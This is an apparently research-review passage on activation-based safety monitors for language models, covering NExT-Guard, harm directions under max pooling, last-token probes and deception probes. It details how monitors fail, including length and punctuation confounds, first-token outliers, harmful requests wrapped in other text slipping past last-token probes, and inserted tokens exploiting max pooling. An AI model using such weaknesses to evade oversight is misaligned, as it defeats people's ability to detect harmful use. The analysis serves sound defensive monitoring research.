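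A latent can be active on hundreds of tokens, so the experimenter has to choose which one to use. Most choose the token where the latent's value is highest. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this choice depends on the dictionary, since two dictionaries can give the same latent its highest value at different tokens.

Noël measured the consequences by training six dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and six for Gemma 3 1B. Each set started from the same random weights, so that latents with the same number could be compared. Within a set, the dictionaries each differed in only one training choice, such as the learning rate, the number of active latents or the order of the data. For any two dictionaries in a set, only 13.9% of latents in Gemma 2 2B and 11.3% in Gemma 3 1B had their highest value on the same token. In Gemma 2 2B, random choices among the tokens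 where a latent was active would have agreed 3.5% of the time.

The ablation effects varied between latents, dictionaries and tokens. Part of that variance would normally count as disagreement between the dictionaries about how much a particular latent matters. Noël measured this part first with each dictionary using its own preferred tokens, then with all six using the same tokens:

| Model | Own tokens | Same tokens | Same tokens, chosen by a different rule |
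|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.9% | 2.4% | 6.3% |

Most of the apparent disagreement in the main comparison therefore came from measuring at different tokens. The evidence is weaker for Gemma 3 1B, where about half of the original disagreement remained under the alternative rule for choosing shared tokens. The main rule favoured tokens where all six dictionaries had high values, and so avoided those where they differed most. The comparison also covers only latents active at shared tokens in all six dictionaries (93 in one model and 53 in the other).

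Agreement on the top token was lower with larger evaluation sets, because they contain more tokens to choose from. In Gemma 2 2B, it fell from 18.1% to 10.0% with 16 times as much text. Released dictionaries have the same problem as small experimental ones. Among six released Gemma Scope dictionaries, pairs agreed on the top token for 30% to 48% of matched latents.

These results concern the choice of token and are not evidence that ablation effects depend on distance from the start. In an earlier analysis of Gemma 2 2B, differences between tokens for the same latent accounted for 67.4% of the variance. But a token's relative position in the text, the latent's value and its rank among the chosen tokens together explained only 0.5% of those differences. Why a latent matters more at one token than another is still unknown.

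For a monitor, it makes sense to ablate latents at the tokens the monitor will read, and to use the same tokens for every dictionary being compared. This is an inference from Noël's results, which don't include a safety classifier. Ablation also can't establish that a latent represents harm, because removing a genuine position feature could change the model's predictions too.

Noël also tested the effect of including the first token in an evaluation, which the Gemma Scope developers had excluded from training. The cosine similarity between the activation and its reconstruction was 0.44 at that token, compared with about 0.93 elsewhere. Including it lowered the share of variance explained by one released dictionary from 0.863 to −3.5. The squared error was therefore 4.5 times the variance, far worse than if the dictionary had always guessed the average activation. This supports the earlier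 warning against reading a dictionary's latents at tokens excluded from its training.

### NExT-Guard

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that reads latents while a language model is writing and can stop the output partway through. The main version reads latents from Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a safety classifier that normally judges complete texts. The monitor needs labels only for whole texts, whereas most streaming monitors need training data with a label for every token.

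To select latents, Fang and colleagues take the highest value of each latent in every safe and unsafe sample. They then score latent j by

s_j = (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe)

Here μ is the average of these maximum values in each class and σ is their standard deviation. The monitor keeps the latents with the highest scores, typically 32. As the model writes, each token gets a risk score

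c_t = Σ s_j · v_j(t)

where v_j(t) is the value of latent j at token t and the sum runs over the selected latents. The monitor stops the output when this score passes a threshold.

It had an average F1 score of 84.3 on three sets of responses, compared with 77.0 for the best streaming monitor trained on token labels. F1 combines the share of unsafe examples caught with the share of flags that are correct. On three sets of prompts, the averages were 90.8 and 84.4.

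#### Tokens the monitor excludes

The monitor leaves out the chat template's special tokens because they often have unusually large norms and because dictionaries are usually trained on ordinary text. It formats the input with plain words such as "User:" instead. During monitoring, it reads only the request and the response.

The monitor ignores "User", which probably removes the first-token outlier, because Qwen models add no BOS token and the massive activation should therefore fall on "User". Fang and colleagues describe this exclusion only for monitoring. If "User" was included during latent selection, its latents would have the same values in every sample, because no earlier token could affect them. A latent that always peaked on "User" would then have the same average in both classes and a selection score of zero, so it would be left out of the monitor even if it also responded to harmful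 content elsewhere.

Outliers at other positions, which Qwen-2.5-7B appears to have, could still get through if they fall inside the request or response.

#### Whether position latents could enter

Excluding the template does nothing about latents that change gradually along the text. Suppose that safe samples have 100 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 40, and unsafe ones have 180, with a standard deviation of 60. A latent with value 0.01t reaches its maximum at the last token, so its selection score is

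(1.8 − 1.0) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.80

A latent that responds only to harmful content could rank below the position latent. For example, it would score 0.65 if it reached a value of 5 in 30% of unsafe samples and was never active in safe ones. During monitoring, the position latent would add 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 to the risk score at token 500 of any text, more than the 3.3 that the content latent would add when it activates on harmful content. A long benign response could then trigger the monitor because of its length.

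Differences in text length can also help latents that don't track position separate the classes. A latent that is active at random on 1% of tokens has a 63% chance of being active at least once in 100 tokens and an 87% chance in 200. Its average maximum activation will therefore be higher in whichever class has longer texts.

Fang and colleagues report that correlation, mutual information and F1 produce rankings very similar to their own. This doesn't rule out a length effect, because all these measures increase with any association with the label, including one due to length. Fang and colleagues did not compare safe and unsafe samples of equal length, which would have been a more direct check.

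A version of the monitor that feeds the latents into a random forest classifier has even weaker protection against position latents. It first scores each latent by the F1 of a rule that calls a text unsafe if the latent is active anywhere in it, then keeps the 10,000 highest-scoring latents. If half the samples are unsafe, a dense latent that is active somewhere in every text gets an F1 of 0.67, while a latent that is active in 40% of unsafe texts and no safe ones gets 0.57. Dense position latents could therefore be selected ahead of precise content latents, although the random forest might not end up using them.

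Some published results suggest that position does not dominate the main version of the monitor. Fang and colleagues show several selected latents that activate on clearly harmful phrases. The monitor also worked well with dictionaries from layers 18 and 27, but its F1 was about 20 points lower with layer 9. If Qwen3-8B resembles Gemma 2 2B, latents that track sentences and paragraphs should be less common in the two later layers, though latents that track distance from the start could still be present.

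The best evidence on this point is when each monitor stops the output. Human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and Fang and colleagues compared its relative position with where each monitor stopped. NExT-Guard's distribution closely followed the annotators', while two monitors trained on token labels tended to stop too early. A risk score that mainly increased with position should have produced more late stops. However, matching distributions can hide errors in individual responses, and the test used only responses that contained unsafe text, so it doesn't measure false alarms on long benign ones.

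## A harmful-intent direction measured in twelve models

NExT-Guard leaves out the tokens most likely to distort its score. In a study of twelve small models, Llorente-Saguer instead fitted a harm direction to the maximum over a prompt's tokens. The direction worked well in most models and layers, but in the three Qwen2.5 models it became much less accurate across the middle layers. The cause is unknown. The first token's massive activation could explain the drop, but this is an untested inference, and some of the evidence goes against it.

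### Models, prompts and fitting

The models have roughly 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters and come from four families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma 3. Each family supplies a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" chat model, which no longer refuses harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) found that one direction in the residual stream controls refusal in 13 open chat models. Abliteration builds on this work, since removing that direction from the weights stops a model from refusing.

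The prompts come from five collections:

| Collection | Content | For fitting | For choosing a layer | For evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 100 | 50 | 370 |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful goals | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Alpaca | Everyday instructions | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| XSTest | Harmless prompts that look harmful | 0 | 0 | 250 |

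At each layer, the pooled vector f holds the largest value of each dimension d over the prompt's tokens:

f_d = max over t of h_{t,d}

The simplest direction is the difference of means, scaled to length 1:

w = (μ_harmful − μ_benign) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_benign‖

A prompt's score is then w · f. A second method starts from this direction and adjusts it to increase a smooth approximation of the AUROC, the average over all harmful–benign pairs of

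σ(w · (f_harmful − f_benign))

where σ is the logistic function. A third method optimizes the direction in a similar way but scores a prompt by the angle between f and w, so the length of f has no effect. Averaged over the twelve models, the results were:

| Method | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Optimized direction | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Optimized angle | 0.962 | 0.607 |

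These averages somewhat overstate how well the method generalizes to other datasets, because 55% of the harmful evaluation prompts come from AdvBench, which also supplied the harmful prompts for fitting. With Alpaca as the benign set, the optimized direction caught 87% of AdvBench prompts at 1% FPR, but only 60% of HarmBench and 65% of JailbreakBench prompts. WildGuard, a text classifier with 7 billion parameters, caught 99.6% of all harmful prompts. It takes about 50 milliseconds per prompt, while the direction adds about 4 milliseconds to a model that is already running.

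A random direction had an average AUROC of 0.641. Llorente-Saguer reverses any score with an AUROC below 0.5, so chance would give about 0.51 with this many prompts. The pooled vectors of the two classes must therefore differ in many dimensions. Prompt length could contribute to the difference, because the maximum over more tokens tends to be larger. If a dimension's values were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, their expected maximum would be 1.54 over 10 tokens and 1.87 over 20. A difference of 0.33 in each of Qwen2.5's 896 dimensions gives a vector of norm about 10, which would separate the two lengths almost perfectly. Real activations are correlated across tokens and dimensions, so the effect must be much weaker. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, had an AUROC of only 0.587, but this is weak evidence against a length effect because perplexity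 averages over tokens.

### The full stop at the end of AdvBench prompts

Length may be a confounder here. The full stops that Llorente-Saguer stripped from the AdvBench prompts were definitely a confounder, because final punctuation alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99.

A developer could have used the held-out collections to detect a monitor that relied on final punctuation, but only by looking at each collection separately. A rule that flags any prompt with final punctuation would catch all 370 AdvBench prompts and none of the other 300 harmful ones. On the whole evaluation set, it would have an AUROC of about 0.78 and a TPR of 55% at 1% FPR, which a developer could mistake for the performance of a mediocre harm detector. Its AUROC would be almost 1 on AdvBench and about 0.5 on HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

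The full stop may well have inflated an earlier result. In *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) scored AdvBench and Alpaca prompts by the activation at their last token and did not mention stripping punctuation. For the chat version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, the angle between a prompt's activation and the average benign activation gave an AUROC of 0.951. In the later study, the same kind of score gave 0.580 on the same model and two collections. Max pooling and a different layer could also account for part of that drop.

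Another detail in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* points to the full stop. The angles of harmful prompts, measured from the direction in which benign prompts vary most, had a standard deviation of 2 to 3 degrees, compared with 10 to 16 for benign prompts. Prompts that all end in the same token would cluster this tightly. Llorente-Saguer suspected a related cause, a sentence template that the AdvBench prompts share. Stripping the full stop doesn't remove such a template, so the results on HarmBench and JailbreakBench are the better guide to how well the direction detects harm.

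### Max pooling and the last token give different directions

For the four chat models, Llorente-Saguer also fitted a mean-difference direction to the last token of chat-formatted prompts, following Arditi and colleagues. It was about 73 degrees from the direction fitted to max-pooled activations, which gives a cosine of about 0.3. That is roughly ten times the typical value for two random directions in 896 dimensions, so the two fitted directions are related, but they are far from identical.

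Two directions can be far apart and still depend on the same information. To test this, Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction w from the activations at one layer and fitted a new direction to what was left:

x′ = x − (x · w)w

The table gives the AUROC of the optimized direction before and after the removal:

| Chat model | Last token | Max over chat-formatted prompt | Max over raw prompt |
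|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.991 → 0.719 | 0.929 → 0.949 | 0.968 → 0.969 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.988 → 0.802 | 0.990 → 0.991 | 0.982 → 0.982 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.999 → 0.601 | 0.996 → 0.997 | 0.981 → 0.982 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.994 → 0.729 | 0.996 → 0.997 | 0.991 → 0.981 |

The large drop for the last token is partly a result of how the test is constructed. Since w is the difference between the two class averages, removing it makes those averages equal in the fitting data, whether or not the model represents harm along a single direction. The results for max pooling are more informative because they show that a max-pooled monitor can work without the direction that a last-token monitor relies on.

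This means that an artifact could ruin one reading without affecting the other. It doesn't establish that the model itself represents harm in two ways. A max-pooled vector combines entries from different tokens, so the model never computes with it, and the harm direction found in such vectors may come partly from the pooling.

### How each reading treats one outlier token

A hypothetical example uses 20-token prompts and two dimensions. In the spiking dimension, the first token has a value of 5,000 in benign prompts and 5,050 in harmful ones, a difference of 1%, and all other tokens have 0. In the harm dimension, the first token has 0, and every other token has 1 in benign prompts and 2 in harmful ones.

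| Reading | Spiking dimension, benign and harmful | Harm dimension, benign and harmful | Spike's share of the squared class difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 5,000 and 5,050 | 1 and 2 | 99.96% |
| Mean | 250 and 252.5 | 0.95 and 1.90 | 87% |
| Last token | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 0% |
| Max without the first token | 0 and 0 | 1 and 2 | 0% |

Max pooling keeps the outlier at full size regardless of prompt length, while mean pooling shrinks it more for longer prompts. If the harmful prompt had 40 tokens, its mean in the spiking dimension would be 126 instead of 252.5, and the class difference in that dimension would grow from 2.5 to 124.

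The sign of the spike also matters. If the first token's value were −5,000, max pooling would ignore the outlier and return the 0 from another token, but the outlier would still contribute −250 to the mean. Llorente-Saguer acknowledges that max pooling is sensitive to single-token outliers and warns that attackers might exploit this by inserting tokens.

### The drop in Qwen2.5's middle layers

In all three Qwen2.5 models, the mean-difference and optimized directions had an AUROC of about 0.97 in layers 0 and 1. It fell below 0.80 in layers 2 to 20 and recovered to 0.96 in layers 21 to 23. The angle score stayed above 0.95 in the layers where the other two fell. The other nine models showed no such drop. The drop did not affect the headline averages because validation selected layer 22 for the Qwen2.5 models, but it would affect a monitor that reads a middle layer.

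The problem in Qwen2.5's middle layers more likely comes from max pooling than from how those layers represent meaning. Llorente-Saguer suggests that they may compress meaning into a distributed code suited to predicting the next token, which is hard to read by projecting onto one direction. But in the same study, projections of the last token reached an AUROC of 0.991 in layer 12 and 0.977 in layer 14, both in the middle of the affected range. A linear direction can evidently detect harm there, at least at the last token.

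The first token could cause it as follows. Suppose that harmful content shifts 100 ordinary dimensions by 1 each, and that each has a standard deviation of 1 and varies independently. Together these shifts have a length of 10 and separate the classes almost perfectly. Now add one spiking dimension with a value near 5,000, a difference of 50 between the class averages, and a standard deviation of 50 within each class. The mean-difference direction gives this dimension a weight of

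50 / √(50² + 10²) = 0.98

and the AUROC falls to about 0.77. The harm signal is still in the other dimensions, but variation in the spike drowns it out. The figures are illustrative, and a standard deviation of 100 would lower the AUROC to 0.64.

This can happen only if the first token's activation varies between prompts. The study defines the maximum over all token positions and elsewhere describes it as covering the content tokens of the raw prompt. Qwen2.5 adds no BOS token, so under either description the maximum includes the prompt's first token, which differs from prompt to prompt. Llama-3.2 and Gemma 3 add a BOS token, whose constant activation would cancel out of the class difference. This fits the explanation, since neither family shows a drop.

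In the example, if the spike differed by only 0.2% between the classes, its dimension would influence the direction as much as the 100 others combined. The first-token vector that *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* describes in Qwen3-4B is nearly constant, but it could still vary by this much. Llorente-Saguer ran the models in bfloat16, which stores values between 4,096 and 8,192 only in steps of 32, so rounding alone could change a spike of 5,000 by more than 0.2%.

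Normalization protects the model from such changes, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) points out, but it does not protect a projection.

The explanation also has to account for the optimized direction, which could in principle give the spiking dimension no weight. Its training objective may have made that difficult. The logistic function is almost flat when two scores differ by more than about 5, and about 96% of harmful–benign pairs in the example differ by at least that much, so they contribute almost nothing to the adjustment. The optimizer also took at most 300 small steps from the mean-difference direction, so it may have stopped before removing the spike's influence.

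#### Whether the angle score should survive

An angle score first scales each pooled vector to length 1. In the example, this makes the spiking entry about 0.99998 in both classes, since it accounts for nearly all of the vector's length. The harm-related difference shrinks from 10 to about 0.002 but is still far larger than the remaining difference in the spiking entry, so a direction fitted to the scaled vectors can pick up the harm signal. Under the first-token explanation, an angle score can therefore still separate the classes, provided there is only one spiking dimension or several spikes keep the same ratios.

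That condition is strict. If two spikes of similar size changed by 1% relative to each other, their difference after scaling would be several times the harm signal, and the angle score should get worse too. Sun and colleagues measured ratios that were only nearly fixed, which may not be enough here. The calculation also doesn't guarantee that the optimizer would find the right direction. The angle score's survival is therefore compatible with the first-token explanation but only weak evidence for it.

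#### Whether the layers match

The drop has the shape a massive activation would produce, with a sudden start, a long plateau and a recovery near the end. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the plateau in LLaMA2-7B lasts until layer 30 of 32.

The evidence on Qwen2.5 comes from larger models. Sun and colleagues located the blocks that create and cancel the spike in two of them:

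| Model | Number of layers | Layers that create the spike | Layers that cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |

Llorente-Saguer counts layers from 0, so the drop runs from the third to the twenty-first of 24 layers. Scaled to 24 layers, the spike in the 7B model would last from about the fourth layer to the twenty-second or twenty-third. The two ranges nearly match, but neither measurement covers the 0.5B model.

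The spike may also be smaller than 5,000 in that model. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that the largest activations grow with model size within the Qwen2.5 family. If the spike were 1,000, a 1% difference between the classes would be 10, and the spike would influence the direction as much as the 100 other dimensions in the example together.

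#### Evidence that does not fit

The explanation does not easily account for the Qwen3.5 models. They also add no BOS token, and Su and colleagues found massive activations in larger Qwen3.5 models, but Llorente-Saguer saw no comparable drop in the 0.8B versions. The spikes in these small models could be weaker, or they could be negative, in which case max pooling would discard them. No measurements support either possibility.

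*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* also reports that massive activations in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 appear in every token's representation. This seems to conflict with studies that find them mainly at the first token, though a dimension can be unusually large at every token and still peak much higher at the first. If the damaging values do occur at all tokens, the damage doesn't come specifically from the first one.

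The projection test above gives an AUROC of 0.968 for max-pooled raw prompts in the Qwen2.5 chat model at layer 12, but the study's own layer-by-layer results put the optimized direction below 0.80 at that layer. Llorente-Saguer does not explain the discrepancy.

A difference in the optimizer could explain it. At the layer selected for this model, the mean difference had an AUROC of 0.975 in both the main results and a related projection test, but the optimized direction had 0.988 in one and 0.992 in the other. This suggests that the two tests used the same activations but optimized the direction differently. A more effective optimizer might have found a direction that excludes the spiking dimension at layer 12, which would fit the first-token explanation. Alternatively, the later test may have pooled different tokens.

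### Refitting without the first token

The deciding experiment is to refit the directions in layers 2 to 20 with position 0 left out of the maximum, then compare the results on the same evaluation prompts. If the first token is the cause, the mean-difference AUROC should rise from below 0.80 to near the 0.96 or 0.97 of the outer layers. The mean difference is the better test because, unlike the optimized direction, it doesn't depend on training settings. The experiment would be easy to run because the code is public and all the main results for the twelve models take about 36 minutes to reproduce on a laptop graphics card.

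A rise would be strong evidence for the explanation, but massive activations could still be the cause if nothing changed. Delisle and Tan's results suggest that Qwen2.5-7B has outliers beyond the first position. *House of Cards* (2024) found that Mistral-7B, when run without a BOS token, had its massive activations at the first full stop instead of the first token. Stripping final punctuation would not remove a full stop or comma in the middle of a prompt.

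Recording which token supplies the maximum in each dimension would show where the outliers are. If a few dimensions have values in the hundreds or thousands that come from other positions, the next step is to exclude those tokens and refit. If the AUROC is still below 0.80, the massive-activation explanation is wrong, and something else about max pooling must be obscuring the harm signal in Qwen2.5's middle layers.

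## Reading the last token or pooling over the prompt

A monitor that reads only the last token excludes the first token's activation, which is the suspected cause of the drop in Qwen2.5. However, it must detect harmful content from the last token's activation alone, and studies that compare read positions report conflicting results on how well this works.

### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic compared reading the last token with pooling over the prompt in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, using the middle layer of an 18-layer research model and of Claude 3 Sonnet. Some classifiers took raw activations as input, and others took the latents of a sparse autoencoder. All the training prompts were synthetic, while the test prompts included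 several synthetic sets and one written by people.

Max pooling beat last-token reading on the synthetic sets but did worse on the human-written set. Bricken and colleagues were not sure why, but suggested that max pooling overfits to synthetic data because it gives the classifier about 100 times more active latents per prompt. Each token can add only its own active latents, so a hundredfold increase implies prompts of roughly 100 tokens or more. Longer prompts will tend to have more active latents, which gives a pooled classifier another way to pick up length.

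Another of their results supports the overfitting explanation. They found a latent that responded to formatting rather than biology and was active in 10% to 15% of the examples, mostly harmless ones, in three synthetic sets. When they removed it and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets but not on the human-written one. The classifier had therefore learned a correlation that helped only on synthetic data. Max pooling gives such a latent more chances to affect the classifier's output, because the latent can be active anywhere in the prompt.

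The format of the prompts also mattered. Anthropic's chat models learn from conversations with turns marked by "Human" and "Assistant" tags. Bricken and colleagues found that the data for the language model, the dictionary and the classifier must all include these tags or all leave them out. Adding the tags to the classifier's data improved the classifiers that read latents, and Bricken and colleagues report that consistent tags also matter for raw activations. They describe this work as preliminary, and the models are now old, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of which way of reading activations is best today.

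### Final-token probes that miss harmful requests

*Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) tested last-token reading on three chat models. Its probes follow the design of SafeSwitch, an earlier safety system that reads the last prompt token before the model starts to answer. A second component steers the model towards refusing, but only if the probe flags the request.

Doda trained the probes on direct harmful requests and benign prompts. The main test used harmful requests from SorryBench, first on their own and then with other text around them. The benign test prompts came from XSTest and only look harmful.

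| Last-token probe | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Requests inside other text caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes caught 99.2% to 99.8% of direct requests from AdvBench and 96.2% to 100% of those from HarmBench, so unfamiliar requests alone do not explain their failures. A lower threshold would catch more of the surrounded requests, but it would also flag more benign prompts.

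Giving the probe more capacity did not reliably help either. The probe first compresses the activation to 64 numbers. Increasing this to 1,024 raised the share of surrounded requests the probe caught from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed it in Mistral, and lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3.

Doda also found that between 2.4% and 3.5% of the squared length of the difference between missed requests and benign prompts lay in the 64 dimensions that the probe reads. For a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, the expected share is 64/4,096, or about 1.6%, so the probe could detect very little of what set the missed requests apart.

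This explains the misses but doesn't prove that the last token lacks the necessary information. The training data contained no requests surrounded by other text, so training gave the probes no signal for learning the directions that identify them. Training a last-token probe on such requests would test whether the information is there. If the probe caught new ones without flagging benign prompts in similar text, the cause of the misses would be the training data rather than the read position.

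### The signal at earlier tokens

To see whether the harmful request was detectable earlier, Doda applied the same probes at every token. Doda could locate the original request in 35% to 55% of the missed prompts, depending on the model. In all of these, the probe's score passed the threshold somewhere within the request. For Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

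These high scores are weak evidence, because the probe also gave high scores to tokens in benign prompts. In Llama, the highest score in each XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998. Max pooling over the prompt therefore flagged 100% of both the surrounded requests and the benign prompts in all three models.

A rate of exactly 100% could come from the chat template alone. The template's opening tokens are the same in every prompt, and the causal mask prevents later text from affecting them, so the probe gives them the same scores every time. If it scores one of them above the threshold, max pooling flags every prompt. A massive activation could cause such a score, but so could an ordinary one, since the probe was trained only on last tokens. Doda doesn't report which tokens supplied the maximum. Repeating the test on the user's text alone would show whether the template was responsible.

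Better evidence comes from a model of the whole sequence of activations in the user's text. Doda compressed each activation to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which treat a sequence as moving between a few unobserved states. One learned from direct harmful requests and the other from benign prompts. For a text of T tokens with compressed activations z₁ to z_T, the score is

s = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

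The score is high when the sequence looks more like those of harmful requests. Doda chose the threshold on the training data, which again contained no surrounded requests:

| Sequence model | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests inside other text caught | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Share of the last-token probe's misses caught | 94.4% | 89.8% | 94.5% |
| Benign prompts flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

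The sequence model caught more harmful requests than the last-token probe and flagged fewer benign prompts, so a different threshold can't explain the gain. Earlier tokens seem to carry a useful signal, but prompt length could account for part of the result. Within each test set, Doda measured the rank correlation between length and score, which was between 0.25 and 0.48 in five of six cases and about zero in the other. Doda concludes that the score isn't purely a measure of length.

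That conclusion is reasonable within each set, but the relevant comparison is between sets. The surrounding text makes requests longer, while XSTest prompts are short. If longer prompts tend to score higher, length would help the model both catch the surrounded requests and avoid flagging XSTest prompts. Dividing by T doesn't remove this effect, because the early positions, where activations change fastest, make up more of a short text. The evaluation lacks a control set of harmless requests inside the same surrounding text. Doda leaves tests that control for length to future work.

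### Four read positions in *Latent Safety Probes*

In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared probes that read the token in the middle of the prompt, the last prompt token, the first response token, or the mean of the first eight response tokens. They tested every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma 3 12B. At each position, the probes predicted either whether the request was harmful or whether the model's response was unsafe.

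For harmful requests, AUROC was above 0.95 across the middle and late layers at the last prompt token and at both response positions. For unsafe responses, the highest AUROC was 0.941. In the three models with repeated runs, AUROC for unsafe responses differed by −0.003 to +0.009 at the best response position compared with the best prompt position. In Gemma, it was higher by 0.033 or 0.059, depending on how the probe was trained, but these gains come from a single run.

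Waiting for the response therefore seems to add little, but Li and colleagues warn about several flaws in the data. Some requests appeared in both the training and test splits, so a probe could succeed by recognizing requests from training. The prompts also contained item numbers that correlated with the label. Any token after such a number can carry information about it, so this leak could raise the scores at several positions and hide real differences between them.

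One group of probes was also trained on eight-token continuations in which the model always chose its most likely next token, but tested on the first eight tokens of stored responses. Probes trained on the stored responses predicted unsafe responses better. A read position can therefore score worse in a comparison just because its training activations came from different text than its test activations.

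Li and colleagues later ran a separate study with corrected numbering and with all copies of a request in the same split. Their probe used only the last prompt token, in chat format, to predict whether the response would be unsafe. The AUROC was 0.983 in Llama, 0.938 in Gemma, 0.899 in Mistral and 0.889 in Qwen3. In Llama it was still 0.973 among harmful requests alone, so the probe was detecting more than harmful topics. This is good evidence that one well-chosen token can be enough, but the corrected study did not compare the last token with other positions.

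### Deception probes where token selection barely mattered

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of tokens had almost no effect. They trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B. In the training data, the model's reply was a factual statement, and a system prompt before it told the model to be either honest or deceptive. The researchers varied the system prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens, then measured how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained:

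| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Token selection explains only 0.6 of the 29.4 percentage points of variance in Gemma that are not due to system prompts, or about 2%, so the large share for system prompts isn't the only reason the share for tokens is small.

The range of options was narrow, though. The probes used the first five tokens of the reply, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, or only the chat template's tokens. None used max pooling or read only the last token of the prompt. The result therefore doesn't conflict with those of Doda or Bricken and colleagues, who compared very different readings.

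### Why the results differ

A major reason is where the relevant evidence appears in the text. In the deception data, the system prompt comes before the reply, so every token of the reply can reflect whether the instructions were honest or deceptive. Averaging over five tokens should therefore give similar results to averaging over ten.

Bajwa and Poesio trained last-token, mean and attention probes on the same model for three behaviours and found that the best way to read the activations depended on the task. Evidence of a high-stakes situation is spread over the conversation. On real conversations, the best mean-pooled probe had an AUROC of 0.774 and the attention probe 0.755, compared with 0.687 for the better of the two last-token probes. For sycophancy, a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879 on a new set of maths questions, and the mean-pooled probes did worst. The replies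 in that dataset shared a template and differed mainly in the final answer, so averaging diluted the signal from the answer. Attention pooling stayed competitive because it could learn to weight the answer heavily.

McKenzie and colleagues also found that last-token probes did consistently worse than other probes on high-stakes situations. Attention, mean and softmax pooling did best. Softmax pooling gives more weight to higher-scoring tokens. A request for dangerous instructions may be more like the sycophancy case, where a few words are decisive, but those words need not come at the end.

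Another reason is whether the researchers refit the probe for each reading. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, provide a clean test, although on truthfulness and sentiment, not harm. For max pooling, they took a direction fitted to last tokens and applied it to every token. For mean pooling, they fitted a new direction to the averaged activations. The last two columns give the change in AUROC from last-token reading:

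| Task | Model | Last token | Max pooling | Mean pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma 3 12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma 3 12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

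Max pooling was significantly worse in all six cases, and mean pooling's gains on sentiment were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Sadeghi and Becker caution that the losses show only that a last-token direction doesn't carry over to other tokens. A direction fitted to all tokens might do better.

The first token can't explain the losses on truthfulness, because Sadeghi and Becker left it out of the score by pooling only over the answer, which came after the question. The losses were still at least as large as those on sentiment, where they pooled over the whole review. The mismatch between fitting and use can cause considerable losses without any outlier. Doda's max-pooling test had the same mismatch, so its 100% false-positive rate is weak evidence about a probe trained with max pooling from the start.

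The studies also measure different things. Doda reports the share of prompts flagged at a fixed threshold, which can change greatly when all the scores shift, even if AUROC stays the same. Natarajan and colleagues report shares of variance. If AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.10 across their probes, a choice that explained 0.6% of the variance would account for a spread of only

√0.006 × 0.10 ≈ 0.008

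But this is an average effect, which would be zero if one reading gained 0.10 on one kind of deception and lost 0.10 on another. Bajwa and Poesio's results reverse in this way between high-stakes situations and sycophancy, so averaging over both behaviours could hide the effect of read position on each.

### What last-token reading avoids

Reading only the last token avoids the direct effects that a first-token outlier has on pooled scores. The outlier could still affect the score indirectly, because the last token's activation depends on attention to earlier tokens, including the sink. However, normalization limits the outlier's size before the attention step.

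It also avoids the tendency of a maximum to rise with the number of tokens, which matters most for very long inputs such as those Kramár and colleagues considered for Gemini. A single alarming word also can't decide the score. He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* that pooling methods dominated by a few high-scoring tokens raise false alarms on benign text with sensitive technical terms.

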